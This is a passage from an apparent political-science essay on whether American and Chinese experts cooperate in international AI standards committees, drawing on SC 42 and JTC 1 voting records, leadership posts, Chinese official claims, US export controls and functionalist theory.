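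Some of the European advantage may have a simpler cause. Each European country has its own vote in ISO, while the United States has one. A 1991 agreement also lets CEN, the European standards committee, take the lead on some drafts, which can then become international standards without further technical discussion in ISO. These arrangements could help European companies win, but they do not explain why American companies hear about new projects later.

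A bigger problem with applying the survey to AI is that it covered friendly countries. It included no Chinese companies, and its industries were not at the centre of a contest between great powers. Büthe and Mattli found that states play little part in private standard setting, but this may not hold for AI. In a study of ISO, Bjørkholt finds that political and economic relations between states systematically influence the organisation's work, and that states are more likely to pursue standards that match their own technology when that technology could have a large effect worldwide. Bjørkholt treats such results as approximations of cause and effect, but AI is an obvious case where the pattern could apply.

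### What to expect from the American and Chinese bodies

If shared interest fully explains cooperation, ANSI and SAC will keep appointing experts as long as their companies sell in connected markets. Both sides will bargain hard over the text and then mostly follow it, without anyone needing to change their attitude to the other country.

Concern about relative gains would make cooperation more uneven. The side that expects to gain less should resist first on subjects with military uses, and agreement should be easiest on vocabulary or on packages that give each side something. If Krasner is right, the content of standards should shift towards Chinese preferences as China's AI industry grows, even if Chinese experts argue no better than before. Mattli and Büthe note that, under realism, a powerful state that cannot get its way may also set up a rival body.

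Their own theory emphasises organisation. It implies that China should have more influence than its market power alone would give it, because SAC can tell companies and institutes about a new project early and present one position. It also implies that the United States should suffer from its fragmented system. This handicap may be smaller than usual in AI, because American companies settle their position on SC 42 drafts in a single INCITS committee. A state-run system is also not certain to do well, since it may be better at sending instructions down than at finding out what companies need. Bjørkholt leaves open whether state-centred or market-based systems are more effective in fast-moving information technology.

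### Telling shared interest from functionalism

Cooperation that persists despite unequal gains would support functionalism only if the gains were very unequal. In the game above, China accepts 2 while the United States gets 4, out of self-interest alone, whenever k is below 1/2. Stronger evidence would be a national body that kept working on a standard that left its own companies worse off than having no standard, or that accepted a much smaller gain than its rival's on a subject where its government clearly cared about the difference. Researchers would also have to look across several projects, since a body that loses on one may be compensated on another.

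They would need some estimate of the payoffs, and the survey offers a way to get one. In it, companies reported how often new proposals differed from their current practice and how expensive it would be to switch. A researcher could ask American and Chinese AI companies similar questions about a particular SC 42 draft before the vote, then compare the answers with how the two national bodies voted and how many experts they supplied.

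Trade restrictions could also help distinguish shared interest from functionalism, because a common standard loses much of its value when a restriction closes the market it serves. If shared interest explains the cooperation, experts will drop the affected projects first and carry on with the rest. If functionalism is right, habits and working relationships will keep the affected projects going for longer than the commercial benefits can explain.

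Another difference should appear over time. If Mitrany is right, k should fall as people work together, so a gap that would have ended cooperation in the first year is acceptable in the tenth. In the simple game, the same payoffs produce the same choice in both years. Lieshout's point about sunk investment complicates this test, because companies may become more tolerant only to protect what they have spent. Comparing company employees with academics on the same committee would help, since most academics have no product line to protect.

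Technical arguments are poor evidence for either explanation. In 1986 a Japanese consumer safety association adopted a standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met, ostensibly because Japanese snow was different. The committee had excluded foreign manufacturers from its meetings. Commercial interest could also motivate the technical comments in an AI committee's records. Objections that would cost the objector's own companies money would be more informative, because commercial interest cannot easily explain them.

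## How American and Chinese experts cooperate in AI committees

American and Chinese experts routinely work together on AI standards. They edit drafts together, serve under each other's convenors and meet at least twice a year. It is less clear how much of this work involves issues their governments disagree about.

Von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, found that technical experts from rival countries, including the United States and China, readily collaborate on technical AI standards in transnational organisations, but that governments are much less willing to collaborate on shared ethical standards in international organisations.

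The study attributes the contrast to the actors in an organisation, the issues it works on and the "games" its members play, meaning the strategic situation they face. The actors could matter because an engineer who needs a working product and a diplomat who needs a defensible position will read the same draft differently. The issues could matter because companies can compare two ways of measuring accuracy, but no experiment settles how much surveillance is acceptable. The games could matter because engineers choosing a measure are usually in something like the coordination game, where either standard is better than none, while a government may prefer no agreement on surveillance to one that condemns its own police.

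All three variables change at once. Engineers drafting a technical standard differ from diplomats negotiating an ethical one in who they are, what they are discussing and what they stand to gain. If the engineers agree and the diplomats do not, we can't tell which difference is responsible. Von Ingersleben-Seip calls the supporting empirical analysis "preliminary", which seems right.

SC 42's experts work on societal concerns as well as technical ones, so researchers can use its records to see whether the same kinds of people cooperate less when the subject is less technical.

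### Who holds the posts

Competition for posts began before SC 42 had written anything. Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018), in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, report that people familiar with the process described a hotly contested election for the secretariat, which ANSI won. China got what they call "a consolation of sorts": the committee first met in Beijing, and its chair, Wael Diab, was a senior director at Huawei when he took the job. Diab is American, so nationality is a poor guide to whose interests a post-holder might favour.

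The convenors of the five main working groups in 2025 came from four countries, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

| Working group | Subject | Convenor's country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foundational standards | Ireland |
| 2 | Data | United States |
| 3 | Trustworthiness | Ireland |
| 4 | Use cases and applications | Japan |
| 5 | Computational approaches | China |

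Both the American and the Chinese convenor had predecessors from their own country. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists another American, Wo Chang, as an earlier convenor for data. Tangli Liu of China led the group on computational approaches until April 2022, when the committee confirmed a successor, and Ning Sun, also of China, leads it now. The United States restricted chip sales to China later in 2022, and a Chinese expert was still leading the group three years afterwards. SC 42 appoints convenors for three-year terms, so its members have probably renewed their choice of a Chinese convenor at least once. This fits the functionalist prediction that work continues when relations worsen, though shared interest would explain it equally well.

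Project editors rank below the convenors and look after individual drafts. When SC 42 renewed 27 of these appointments in October 2024, Britain, Germany and Japan had four each, South Korea had three, and the United States and China had two each. Americans and Chinese therefore do most of their joint drafting under an editor from a third country, which may make it easier.

American and Chinese experts sometimes edit standards together. At its Seoul plenary in April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 backed Lingzhong Meng of China and Michael Thieme of the United States as co-editors of a standard for measuring how well AI systems perform four common tasks: sorting items into categories, predicting numbers, grouping similar items and making recommendations. *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) shows that no country objected and that the project was to go to the Chinese-led working group.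 This is about the most direct evidence of cooperation possible, because the two editors have to agree on every change to the text even though their countries are rivals. Companies in both countries also need the same thing on this subject.

### Who objected in 2024

The committee passed 34 resolutions in Seoul, 33 of them unanimously. The United States made the only objection, to a South Korean-edited proposal on AI systems that need little computing power.

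Six months later, in Versailles, members disagreed much more. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) again contains 34 resolutions, but only 21 were unanimous. Four drew abstentions and nine drew objections. Britain objected six times, the United States four times, Germany and Australia twice each, and France and Japan once each. China did not object or abstain at either meeting.

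Most of the 21 unanimous decisions in Versailles were administrative, such as appointing convenors, setting up links with other committees and changing a title. Agreement on these provides little evidence about cooperation under strain. The committee also considered six requests to hold a ballot on a new project, and none passed without at least one abstention.

| Proposed project | Editor's country | Objections | Abstentions |
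|---|---|---|---|
| Describing machine learning models | China | Britain, United States | Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, Luxembourg, South Korea, Sweden |
| Removing identifying details from training data | India | United States | Brazil |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, Britain, United States | Brazil, Germany, Luxembourg |
| Documenting an application's ethical implications | South Korea | Britain, Germany | Australia, Brazil |
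| Human-machine teaming | Japan | None | Brazil |
| Quality of generative AI output | India | Australia, Britain, Germany, United States | Austria, Brazil, Luxembourg, Switzerland |

The United States objected to the Chinese proposal, but it also objected to all three Indian ones. In April, American delegates had not opposed preliminary work on two of the Indian subjects, reliability and the removal of identifying details. They objected only when the committee considered turning that work into full projects. Doubts about the quality or usefulness of the proposals would explain this pattern better than geopolitics, although the resolutions do not record anyone's reasons.

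One Chinese proposal is too few to establish whether countries are less willing to support proposals from China, though the votes allow that reading. Nine countries withheld support from it, more than for any other proposal, and three of them (France, South Korea and Sweden) abstained on nothing else that week. However, eight countries withheld support from the Indian proposal on generative AI, and four of those objected outright.

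That proposal reached the plenary on the recommendation of the data working group, whose convenor is American, but the American national body then objected to it. The rules allow such a split. The American experts in the group may have been more willing to work with a Chinese draft than the people who instruct the delegation. Or they may have disliked the draft all along and failed to persuade their colleagues. The objection apparently did not stop the work. By September 2025, the committee listed "model description" among its new areas, along with the quality of generative AI output.

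China's silence is harder to interpret than American dissent. Chinese delegates may have had no objections, or they may have settled their disagreements in the working groups before the plenary. They also have a tactical reason to stay quiet, because a country that regularly proposes projects needs other members' votes and experts and is unlikely to get them if it opposes those members' projects.

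### Subjects closer to politics

In 2018, Ding and colleagues expected that extending SC 42's work to social and ethical issues would cause serious disagreement among some members. The committee did divide over the 2024 proposal on documenting ethical implications. Germany and Britain opposed it, but it passed without opposition from the United States or China.

Experts and national standards bodies worked on an ethical subject with no recorded quarrel between the United States and China, but they dealt with a part of it that resembles an ordinary documentation problem. The proposal was for an example template in which a company writes down the ethical implications of its product, and nothing in the proposal's title suggests that the template would rule any product out. Governments argue about the other part of the subject, so this case is weaker evidence than it first appears against the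 view that ethical subjects prevent cooperation.

Work on human control of AI is a stronger example of cooperation, because more depends on it. In spring 2021 SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on a document about the controllability of automated AI systems. The document became ISO/IEC TS 8200, edited by Xiaoqi Cao of China, and working-group slides held by the Bureau of Indian Standards congratulate Cao on its publication in 2024. In April 2024 the committee agreed unanimously that a new guide to human oversight, with a Japanese editor, would extend TS 8200. Experts from countries that are wary of Chinese AI were therefore willing to build on a Chinese-edited text about keeping AI under control. Their agreement does not show whether any company designs its systems differently because of that text.

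Military uses are more apparent in SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, which covers all of information technology. JTC 1 held its plenary in Chengdu from 10 to 14 November 2025. The attendance list it published includes the United States, China, Russia and Iran, the kind of membership Mitrany had in mind.

SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China, published a Chinese account of the week. China sent 29 experts to the meeting of just over 100 delegates, though hosts can always send more people. According to this account, Chinese experts led two of the technology trend reports that the committee decided to publish, one on intelligent uncrewed systems, such as drones, and the other on neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on the brain. A Chinese expert will also lead a new group on neuromorphic computing.

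Neither account mentions American resistance, even though drones are an obvious subject for worries about relative gains. But the stakes were still low, since the committee agreed to a report and a workshop, neither of which commits anyone to a standard. When JTC 1 met again in São Paulo in May 2026, with both countries present, it asked the neuromorphic group to continue its analysis and look for possible areas of standardization (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Any resistance is more likely to come when somebody proposes requirements.

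At the Chengdu meeting, Japan, the United States and Britain questioned the scope of the subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces, which has a Chinese chair. This looks more like political alignment than anything in the SC 42 votes, since three allies were challenging a body under Chinese leadership. But standards committees also argue about scope constantly, because a broad remit lets one committee take subjects from another. JTC 1 handled the dispute in the usual way, by having a group within the subcommittee work on clarifying the scope and asking the subcommittee to report back in May.

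Laura Lindsay was chosen as JTC 1's next chair, for 2027 to 2029, at the same meeting in China. *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026), JSA's bilingual edition of decisions by ISO's management board, records that ANSI nominated her and that the board confirmed her appointment. Chinese experts had their convenorships for smart cities and uncrewed aircraft renewed at the meeting. Both sides left with posts, but the record contains no evidence of a deal between them.

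SC 42 has kept meeting too. Standards Australia (2025) expected more than 180 experts at the Sydney plenary in October 2025. American and Chinese representatives both attended the Singapore plenary in April 2026, where the subjects for discussion included a proposed standard for testing generative AI, including by red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Their attendance shows that neither country has left, but it is weak evidence of influence, because a delegate can attend for years without changing a draft.

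### One Chinese-led standard, from proposal to use

ISO/IEC 5259-4 shows more clearly what Chinese leadership involves. It is part of a series on data quality for analytics and machine learning, and it provides a process framework for managing that quality. A model trained on mislabelled or unrepresentative data will usually perform badly, so companies in both countries have good reason to want agreed methods.

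SC 42 agreed in April 2020 to hold a ballot on the project. That October it approved the project plan and assigned it to the data working group, which had an American convenor. In April 2024 the committee approved a request to identify the document as "horizontal", meaning that it is relevant to other committees' work as well as SC 42's. ISO and IEC published the document that year.

China led one part of the series, and the other parts have editors from several countries. In October 2024 these included a Japanese editor for data quality measures, a South Korean for governance and an American, Stephen Kwan, for visualisation. The parts have to use the same terms and fit together, so the experts responsible for them cannot work alone.

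付 reports that Fan Kefeng, vice president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told a press conference in November 2026 that the relevant European Union bodies had adopted the standard as an important technical reference for assessing whether AI complies with the rules. If so, European assessors are using methods whose development China led, and they presumably find them useful.

But Fan's institute supports China's work in SC 42, so the claim would be more convincing if a European regulator had made it. The report of the press conference does not name the European bodies or explain how they use the document, and an assessor who consults a standard as a reference does not have to follow it.

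Even firm evidence of use would not show how much of the text is Chinese in substance. A project's leader usually has the advantage of working from their own first draft, but experts from other countries then spend years changing it. A researcher with access to the working documents could compare the first and last versions and trace which countries' comments led to the changes. If Chinese leaders had accepted American comments that changed much of the text, that would be much better evidence of cooperation than which country led the project.

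### What it means to have led 78 standards

China's regulator announced a much larger number, 78, at the same press conference. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides these into 29 general standards, on subjects such as data governance, human-computer interaction and trustworthiness, and 49 for particular sectors, including smart cities and manufacturing.

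*我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (王, 2026) uses a word for developing standards, so its total of 78 Chinese-led international AI standards can include projects still under way and is not a count of standards in force. One of the officials' examples, a standard on operating models for smart cities, had only just been approved as a project. Another, on predicting when industrial equipment will need maintenance, is a planned series whose first part has been published.

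Officials did not define what it means for China to have "led" a project. It could mean that a Chinese organisation proposed it, that a Chinese expert is its editor, or that China shares the lead with another country. China cannot have decided the content alone, because every new project in SC 42 needs other countries' votes and experts. The smart cities project, for example, already involves experts from 16 countries. A long list of Chinese-led projects is therefore evidence of cooperation as much as of Chinese influence, since other countries agreed to work on each Chinese idea.

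The official count of 29 general standards is hard to reconcile with the list of editors from Versailles, where only two of the 27 renewed appointments were Chinese. Both figures can be correct, because the list omitted some Chinese-led projects (such as ISO/IEC 5259-4), the 29 may include work in other committees, and new projects were added in the two years between the figures. But the gap is too wide for the official count to be a reliable measure of China's share of SC 42's drafting.

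The same caution applies to the number of experts. Jiemian News' *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026) reports that China has registered nearly 400 experts with the relevant ISO bodies. These experts may be spread over many committees, so they do not necessarily make up half of SC 42, which had a little over 800 experts in 2025. Registered experts also differ enormously in how much they do.

Chinese officials described a guide to addressing the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of training data, as the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. That claim depends on what counts as governance, since SC 42 was already considering the Indian-edited project on generative AI output in 2024. China says it developed the guide jointly with several other countries, which Xinhua does not name. SC 42 had listed the risks of generative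 AI among its new areas by September 2025. If American experts are among the contributors, they and their Chinese counterparts would be cooperating on a subject that both governments care about a lot.

### Protocols for AI agents

Countries vote in ISO and IEC, but not in some of the forums where engineers are likely to settle how AI agents communicate. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools and exchanging messages with other systems. If an American retailer's purchasing agent cannot read an offer from a Chinese supplier's agent, both companies may lose the sale. A common protocol therefore brings a more immediate gain than a common way of writing AI policies, so a simple account based on shared interest predicts more cooperation on protocols.

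Von Ingersleben-Seip's argument has the same implication. Engineers can work on protocols at the IETF, at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, or in foundations that companies set up to maintain shared software. These bodies have no national delegations to instruct. If the kind of actor matters, American and Chinese engineers should agree at least as easily there as in SC 42.

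Widespread use of a protocol would not prove that American and Chinese experts cooperate. Anthropic released its Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and data, in 2024 as an open standard that any developer could adopt. A Chinese company that builds it into a product becomes compatible with American software even if its engineers have never discussed the protocol's text with an American. To find the kind of cooperation that matters for Mitrany's theory, researchers would have to examine who writes the drafts, reviews the changes and sits on the committees that approve them. Much of this work happens in public, so it would be easier to trace than the work of a closed ISO working group.

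ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's 2025 plan also covers agents. The American-led data group intended to take up data and context management for agents within a year, and the applications group expected to identify possible projects on agents within three years. If that work takes as long as ISO/IEC 5259-4 did, the standards will appear around 2030, and companies will probably have chosen their protocols by then.

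## How political rivalry reaches the committees

SC 42's records contain few signs of open political conflict, but a government can influence a committee before anyone votes. It can direct its delegates, pay for proposals, set national targets or restrict what engineers may tell each other. Such influence tests the committee's insulation, which is its ability to keep deciding on technical grounds when relations between its members' governments worsen.

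American export law has had the largest documented effect. It led companies to stop sharing information in standards bodies, and the American government took five years to undo the damage. Organised opposition also stopped a major Chinese proposal at the ITU. National strategies have affected officials' statements and the number of Chinese proposals more than committees' decisions.

### How China prepares its experts

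The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) provides the secretariat for SAC/TC28/SC42, China's mirror committee for the international AI committee, SC 42. In July 2025 the mirror committee had 62 expert members, 602 enterprise members and 27 working groups, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). It also had 106 experts registered with SC 42, roughly one in eight of the international committee's total. The mirror committee's working group on international standards planned to submit more proposals, seek leadership posts and turn Chinese standards into international ones.

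The Chinese state sets the general direction. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) names four policy documents that guide the mirror committee. The main one, which the industry ministry issued in 2024, set a target of taking part in at least 20 international standards by 2026. By December 2025 the committee's experts had led six published SC 42 documents and were leading work on five more. That is far below the 29 general AI standards that China's regulator claimed a year later, but SESEC's figure is more useful because it lists every document by number. SESEC also lists a Chinese convenor for the international committee's data group, although SC 42's plan had named an American that September. Either the convenor was replaced in the autumn or SESEC made a mistake.

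Companies and research institutes, however, draft the national AI standards, while the state issues plans, sets up committees, provides resources and supervises the results. Zhu (2024), in *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, calls the system "state-guided but enterprise-led". At the July 2025 meetings, members disagreed about the names of draft standards and about which technical specifications belonged in them, which suggests that a ministry was not dictating the technical content.

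Chinese experts do need official permission, though. SAC/TC 265, another Chinese national committee, posts SAC's forms for approving new ISO and IEC proposals, registering for meetings and applying to join a working group. SAC can therefore stop a proposal before it reaches ISO or IEC, but how often it does so is unknown.

American delegates are also expected to support a common position. Under ANSI's *Guide for U.S. Delegates to ISO and IEC Meetings*, anyone who speaks in a committee meeting speaks for the whole delegation. Delegates settle their differences in private, usually over meals or after hours, and must never undermine the official position. Working-group experts are free to disagree, but ANSI strongly encourages them to stay in line with the national position where they can. It also advises that having an ally present a proposal often helps when the United States has many issues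 to raise.

A united Chinese delegation is therefore not evidence of manipulation, nor is a friendly country's decision to put forward a Chinese idea. The larger difference is still between delegates who answer to a company and those whose institute answers to a ministry.

### Subsidies and bloc voting

Chinese authorities also pay for participation. In March 2022 Beijing's Chaoyang District offered up to 30,000 yuan, then less than $5,000, to organisations that helped write an international standard. The example is from Exovera's *A New "Great Game"?* (2022), a study of Chinese influence written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency. Some Chinese government bodies have encouraged companies to split their submissions, which inflates the totals.

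Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, report that these subsidies have produced a large number of weak proposals. Committees often reject them quickly but still have to read them. Some American companies have left bodies where such proposals are common, such as ITU-T, the part of ITU that writes standards. The subsidies were probably not intended to have these effects.

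In SC 42, a proposal needs other countries' support to become a project, however well funded it is. State help with writing good drafts is likely to matter more than funding, since drafting takes time that a small company may not have.

Bloc voting is a more serious accusation. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Chinese participants in two telecoms meetings had been told to vote for Huawei's proposal. Sheehan and Feldgoise call this a blatant violation of the rules and norms of standards bodies. The tactic works best where each company has its own vote, because ten companies following the same instruction cast ten votes. In SC 42, China has one vote whether it registers ten experts or 106. A large group of experts could still dominate discussion in a small working group, where nobody counts national votes.

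Sheehan and Feldgoise's main argument is that sound procedures are hard to manipulate. A government that wants to force through a bad standard must first get it past experts from other countries. Even then, companies can ignore it, as many have done with ITU-T standards.

They reviewed 15 submissions that American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, had sent to NIST. Only one described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more mentioned the concern. They heard much the same in private from American standards professionals, and tentatively concluded that attempts at manipulation were rare and mostly unsuccessful.

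Fifteen submissions are not many, and the organisations may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington. The argument that companies can ignore a bad standard is also weaker when a government makes the standard compulsory. Sheehan and Feldgoise themselves point out that China can push a domestic standard through ITU-T and then require it at home as an "international" one, which puts foreign companies at a disadvantage while appearing to respect trade rules. Their reply is convincing for ISO and IEC, which have demanding procedures, but much less so for ITU.

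### What the study for NIST measured

Congress ordered the NIST study in the defence authorisation act for 2021. Exovera, which carried it out, belongs to an American defence contractor and sells intelligence services to the government. The study measured influence mainly by counting members, leadership posts and written submissions.

| | China, 2012 | China, latest | United States, 2012 | United States, latest |
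|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU members | 16 | 106 (2022) | 114 | 118 (2022) |
| ISO committee secretariats | 51 | 76 (2022) | 119 | 92 (2022) |
| ISO working group convenors | 75 | 226 (2021) | 534 | 421 (2021) |

China gained on every measure, but in ISO it started from a low base and was still behind the United States. Its 76 secretariats were about 10 per cent of the total. In July 2025 the state newspaper China Daily (2025) quoted a figure of around 10 per cent for Chinese leadership of ISO's technical committees. If the two figures measure the same thing, China's share hardly changed in three years.

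In ITU-T, by contrast, Chinese organisations sponsored or co-sponsored 53 per cent of submissions to study groups in 2021, up from 29 per cent in 2012, while the American share stayed around 10 per cent. ITU-T had 2,766 projects between 2017 and 2022, of which 992 named supporting members. At least one Chinese organisation supported 646 of these, or 65 per cent. China did best where places were unlimited, but study group chairs were limited to 11, and it held only one or two of them.

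These figures measure effort better than influence, as Exovera acknowledges. Neither ITU nor ISO publishes the drafting history of a standard, and ISO does not consistently identify editors. Counts can also be misleading. On one ITU question about 5G networks, China made 374 submissions and the United States 134, yet Americans edited 31 of the 70 resulting projects and Chinese experts edited 14.

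Exovera argues that China's more important influence comes from writing basic documents such as terminologies, roadmaps and reference architectures (general plans of how a system's parts fit together). Later standards reuse the categories in these documents. Examples in SC 42 include a Chinese-led reference architecture for knowledge engineering. The argument is plausible, but Exovera does not show how later standards would have differed if someone else had written these documents.

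The study's conclusion about procedures is close to Sheehan and Feldgoise's. Most of the industry experts and other participants it covers thought ISO and IEC had strong enough rules to prevent any one country from gaining outsized influence across the organisation, and saw ITU-T as the exception. The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence because both probably relied on some of the same comments to NIST. Exovera still recommended closely monitoring individual committees on emerging technologies, because a single committee can be vulnerable even when the organisation as a whole is sound.

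### New IP and facial recognition at ITU

The best-documented dispute over content was about the Internet Protocol (IP), the set of rules by which computers address and send data to each other. In 2019 Huawei proposed that ITU start an organisation-wide project on "New IP", an idea it had developed with China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry. Huawei said that future uses, such as holographic calls and very fast responses in critical situations, would need new network technology.

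In 2018 ITU-T set up a group to study the networks of 2030. Its chair, Richard Li, worked for Futurewei, a Huawei subsidiary in the United States, and proposed New IP at the group's first full meeting. ITU's statistics classify Futurewei as an American company, so counts by country would not show its link to Huawei.

Critics at the IETF and elsewhere replied that the proposal misrepresented the existing internet, ignored work already under way, and could divide the internet into "network islands". They also wanted ITU to wait until the IETF and IEEE had dealt with the subject. The Telecommunications Industry Association, an American trade group, called the plan "contrary to the interests of the United States".

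In July 2020 supporters of New IP renamed it Future Vertical Communications Networks. That December the responsible ITU study group voted not to accept any New IP projects and banned discussion of the subject until the end of March 2022.

The motives were both technical and political. IETF engineers would probably have objected to a company of any nationality trying to redesign the internet in a rival organisation, but the trade association argued openly on national grounds. Committees routinely reject proposals that many engineers consider unnecessary, but a ban of more than a year on any discussion of one is unusual.

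The outcome also counts against measuring influence by the number of submissions. China was supplying nearly half of all submissions to ITU-T's study groups when it lost this dispute. An organised coalition could stop a proposal it cared about, even in the organisation where China was most active.

Facial recognition raised more direct questions about values. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Technical choices in such standards are also choices about surveillance, because a specification for a camera network can determine what it records about the people who walk past.

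Approval of such a standard would be weak evidence that anyone had been persuaded. Exovera found that ITU-T recorded only two of its 2,766 projects as "not approved", though it dropped others before they reached approval. Sheehan and Feldgoise point out that companies may ignore the standard. People filmed by the cameras cannot ignore it if their government buys equipment built to it.

ISO and IEC do not screen out politically sensitive contributors. In January 2020 they approved a project on labelling emotions in data, led by experts from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Exovera, the institute supports China's military modernisation and has developed technology for its domestic security services. The committee judged the proposal regardless of who made it, which is what insulating technical work from politics requires. Mitrany's theory offers little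 help in deciding whether that is desirable in this case.

### What the two governments say they want

American policy has become more openly competitive. The Biden administration's standards strategy of May 2023 promised more investment, participation and training to support work that private companies already led. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes the plan's aim of using the American position in standards bodies to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

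Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* suggests that the US administration was more annoyed by "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct than by China. These objections could put American delegates at odds with Europeans as often as with Chinese colleagues.

The plan has had no documented effect on an SC 42 vote. The American objections at the Versailles plenary came in October 2024, nine months before the plan was published. ANSI casts the American vote, so the federal government would have to influence it through persuasion, funding and the experts its agencies send. Americans also have to keep attending a committee to counter anyone's influence there.

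Chinese leaders have linked standards to national power for longer than American leaders have. In a 2014 speech Xi Jinping called for China to help lay the foundations of a new economy and shape its "competition rules". In 2018 SAC and two other state bodies began a research project called China Standards 2035, whose name caused alarm abroad. According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, its recommendations leaned towards a larger role for industry, set off fighting within the bureaucracy and were never fully adopted. The national outline that followed in 2021 set a target for 85 per cent of domestic standards to match international ones, which Sheehan and Feldgoise consider unrealistic.

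China's plan for global AI governance, published in the same month as the American plan, is more conciliatory. Its 13 points include dialogue between national standards bodies, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). The mirror committee's plans for 2026 also included closer ties with ANSI.

Chinese strategy has had practical effects because officials measure it in numbers. SAC's reporting forms record how many posts Chinese experts hold, how many standards they lead and how many votes they cast. People who have to report such numbers will try to raise them, which helps explain both the growth in Chinese proposals and the complaints about their quality. Standards whose content changed because of a Chinese strategy document are much harder to find.

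Strategy may affect the committees more by reducing their work. At the December 2025 meeting, a CESI official described a move towards a "closed-loop" AI industry, in which Chinese suppliers would provide the chips, the models and the tests. Experts from Alibaba Cloud were contributing to SC 42's Chinese-led guide on the risks of generative AI while drafting a Chinese standard on the same subject. They intended to borrow the international framework but rewrite the specifications so heavily that the result would not count as an adoption of it. Many of their colleagues wanted to publish the Chinese text first.

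This arrangement probably reduces conflict in the international committee. Zhu notes that a Chinese standard on generative AI lists violations of "core socialist values" first among the security risks. China does not need to fight for such a clause in SC 42 if it can put one in a national standard. But the international standard is then less useful to a foreign company, which will have to meet different requirements in China.

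### How export controls emptied some chairs

On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to export anything to it that was covered by American export rules. Giving a listed company unpublished technology can count as an export, even in a standards meeting. IEEE briefly barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals.

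The department recognised the problem and issued a temporary licence for work on 5G standards within a week. It later replaced the licence with broader exemptions. The July 2024 rule in the Federal Register (2024) describes these changes.

| Date | Listed organisations covered | What Americans could share without a separate licence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei | Technology needed to develop 5G standards |
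| June 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Some low-level technology and software, within standards organisations |
| September 2022 | Organisations listed under the main provision of the rules | Low-level technology and software and some encryption items, if the standard was to be published |
| July 2024 | Any listed organisation | The same items, including for work on standards already published |

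The early exemptions were too narrow. The 2020 rule did not help Americans whose meetings included a different listed company. The 2022 rule covered more companies, but it left out the provisions under which the department had listed over 400 organisations after June 2020. One organisation told the department that its lawyers would probably forbid it to attend any meeting where a listed company might appear.

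The department itself said that American companies had stopped sharing information and data in international standards bodies. Some of these bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. This happened even though neither ISO nor IEC had changed a rule or excluded anyone, because a committee's procedures could not protect it from a law that applied to its members.

The evidence has gaps. The companies that complained wanted looser controls, and the department published no count of the experts who had fallen silent. In the one well-documented case from AI committees, the controls did not stop the work. In May 2019 ISO and IEC approved a project, led by the Chinese company iFlytek, to write an overview of computational approaches to AI. The United States put iFlytek on the Entity List that October over its part in abuses in Xinjiang, and the 2020 exemption did not cover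 it. ISO and IEC still published the overview in December 2021. But an overview of known methods probably needed little controlled technology, so the controls were less likely to disrupt it. Some Americans may also have stayed away from the project.

Functionalists could argue that the government gave way and granted the exemptions because the technical work was so useful. The department, however, argued that if Americans left, other countries would write the standards without them, which would threaten national security far more than releasing low-level technology would. In this case, concern about relative gains was a reason to keep participating, because leaving would have put the United States further behind.

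American experts were insulated from political rivalry after 2024 because of a political decision. The Commerce Department had restricted their work and later lifted the restrictions, both through its own rules and without a new act of Congress, and it could restrict the work again the same way. A future administration might do so if it decided that China gained more from the committee meetings than the United States did.

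The pressure for change came mostly from companies and standards organisations. In response to nine relevant comments on the 2022 rule, the department extended the exemption to more listed organisations and to work on published standards, and dropped a condition that compliance be voluntary. It did not extend the exemption to more advanced technology. An American engineer can discuss vocabulary or management systems with a listed Chinese company, but would probably still need a licence to explain the unpublished design of an advanced AI chip. Chinese experts have already led one SC 42 report on the hardware used for machine learning, so this limit could matter if the committee moves from overviews to detailed requirements.

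## Neofunctionalism: how cooperation is supposed to spread

The American export controls of 2019 are a problem for Mitrany's theory, which depends on technical work staying separate from politics. They are less of a problem for the theory of Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley who assumed that politics would enter any cooperation that mattered. In his theory, neofunctionalism, politics can even help cooperation spread. Companies, trade unions and officials pursue their own interests through a joint body, find that it cannot give them what they want, and press their governments to give it more to do.

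Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, explain how far the theory departs from Mitrany's. Mitrany expected an organisation's task to determine its form, and he counted on public support for bodies that served people well. Haas gave more weight to the organisation's own staff and to organised interests. The opinions that mattered to him were those of elites, such as party leaders, industrialists and civil servants. He also focused on regions such as Western Europe, which is a reason for caution in applying his theory to a global committee.

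Haas defined integration as a process in which political actors in several countries shift their activities, expectations and loyalties towards a new centre with authority over the existing states. American and Chinese experts could publish standards together for decades without coming close to integration in this sense.

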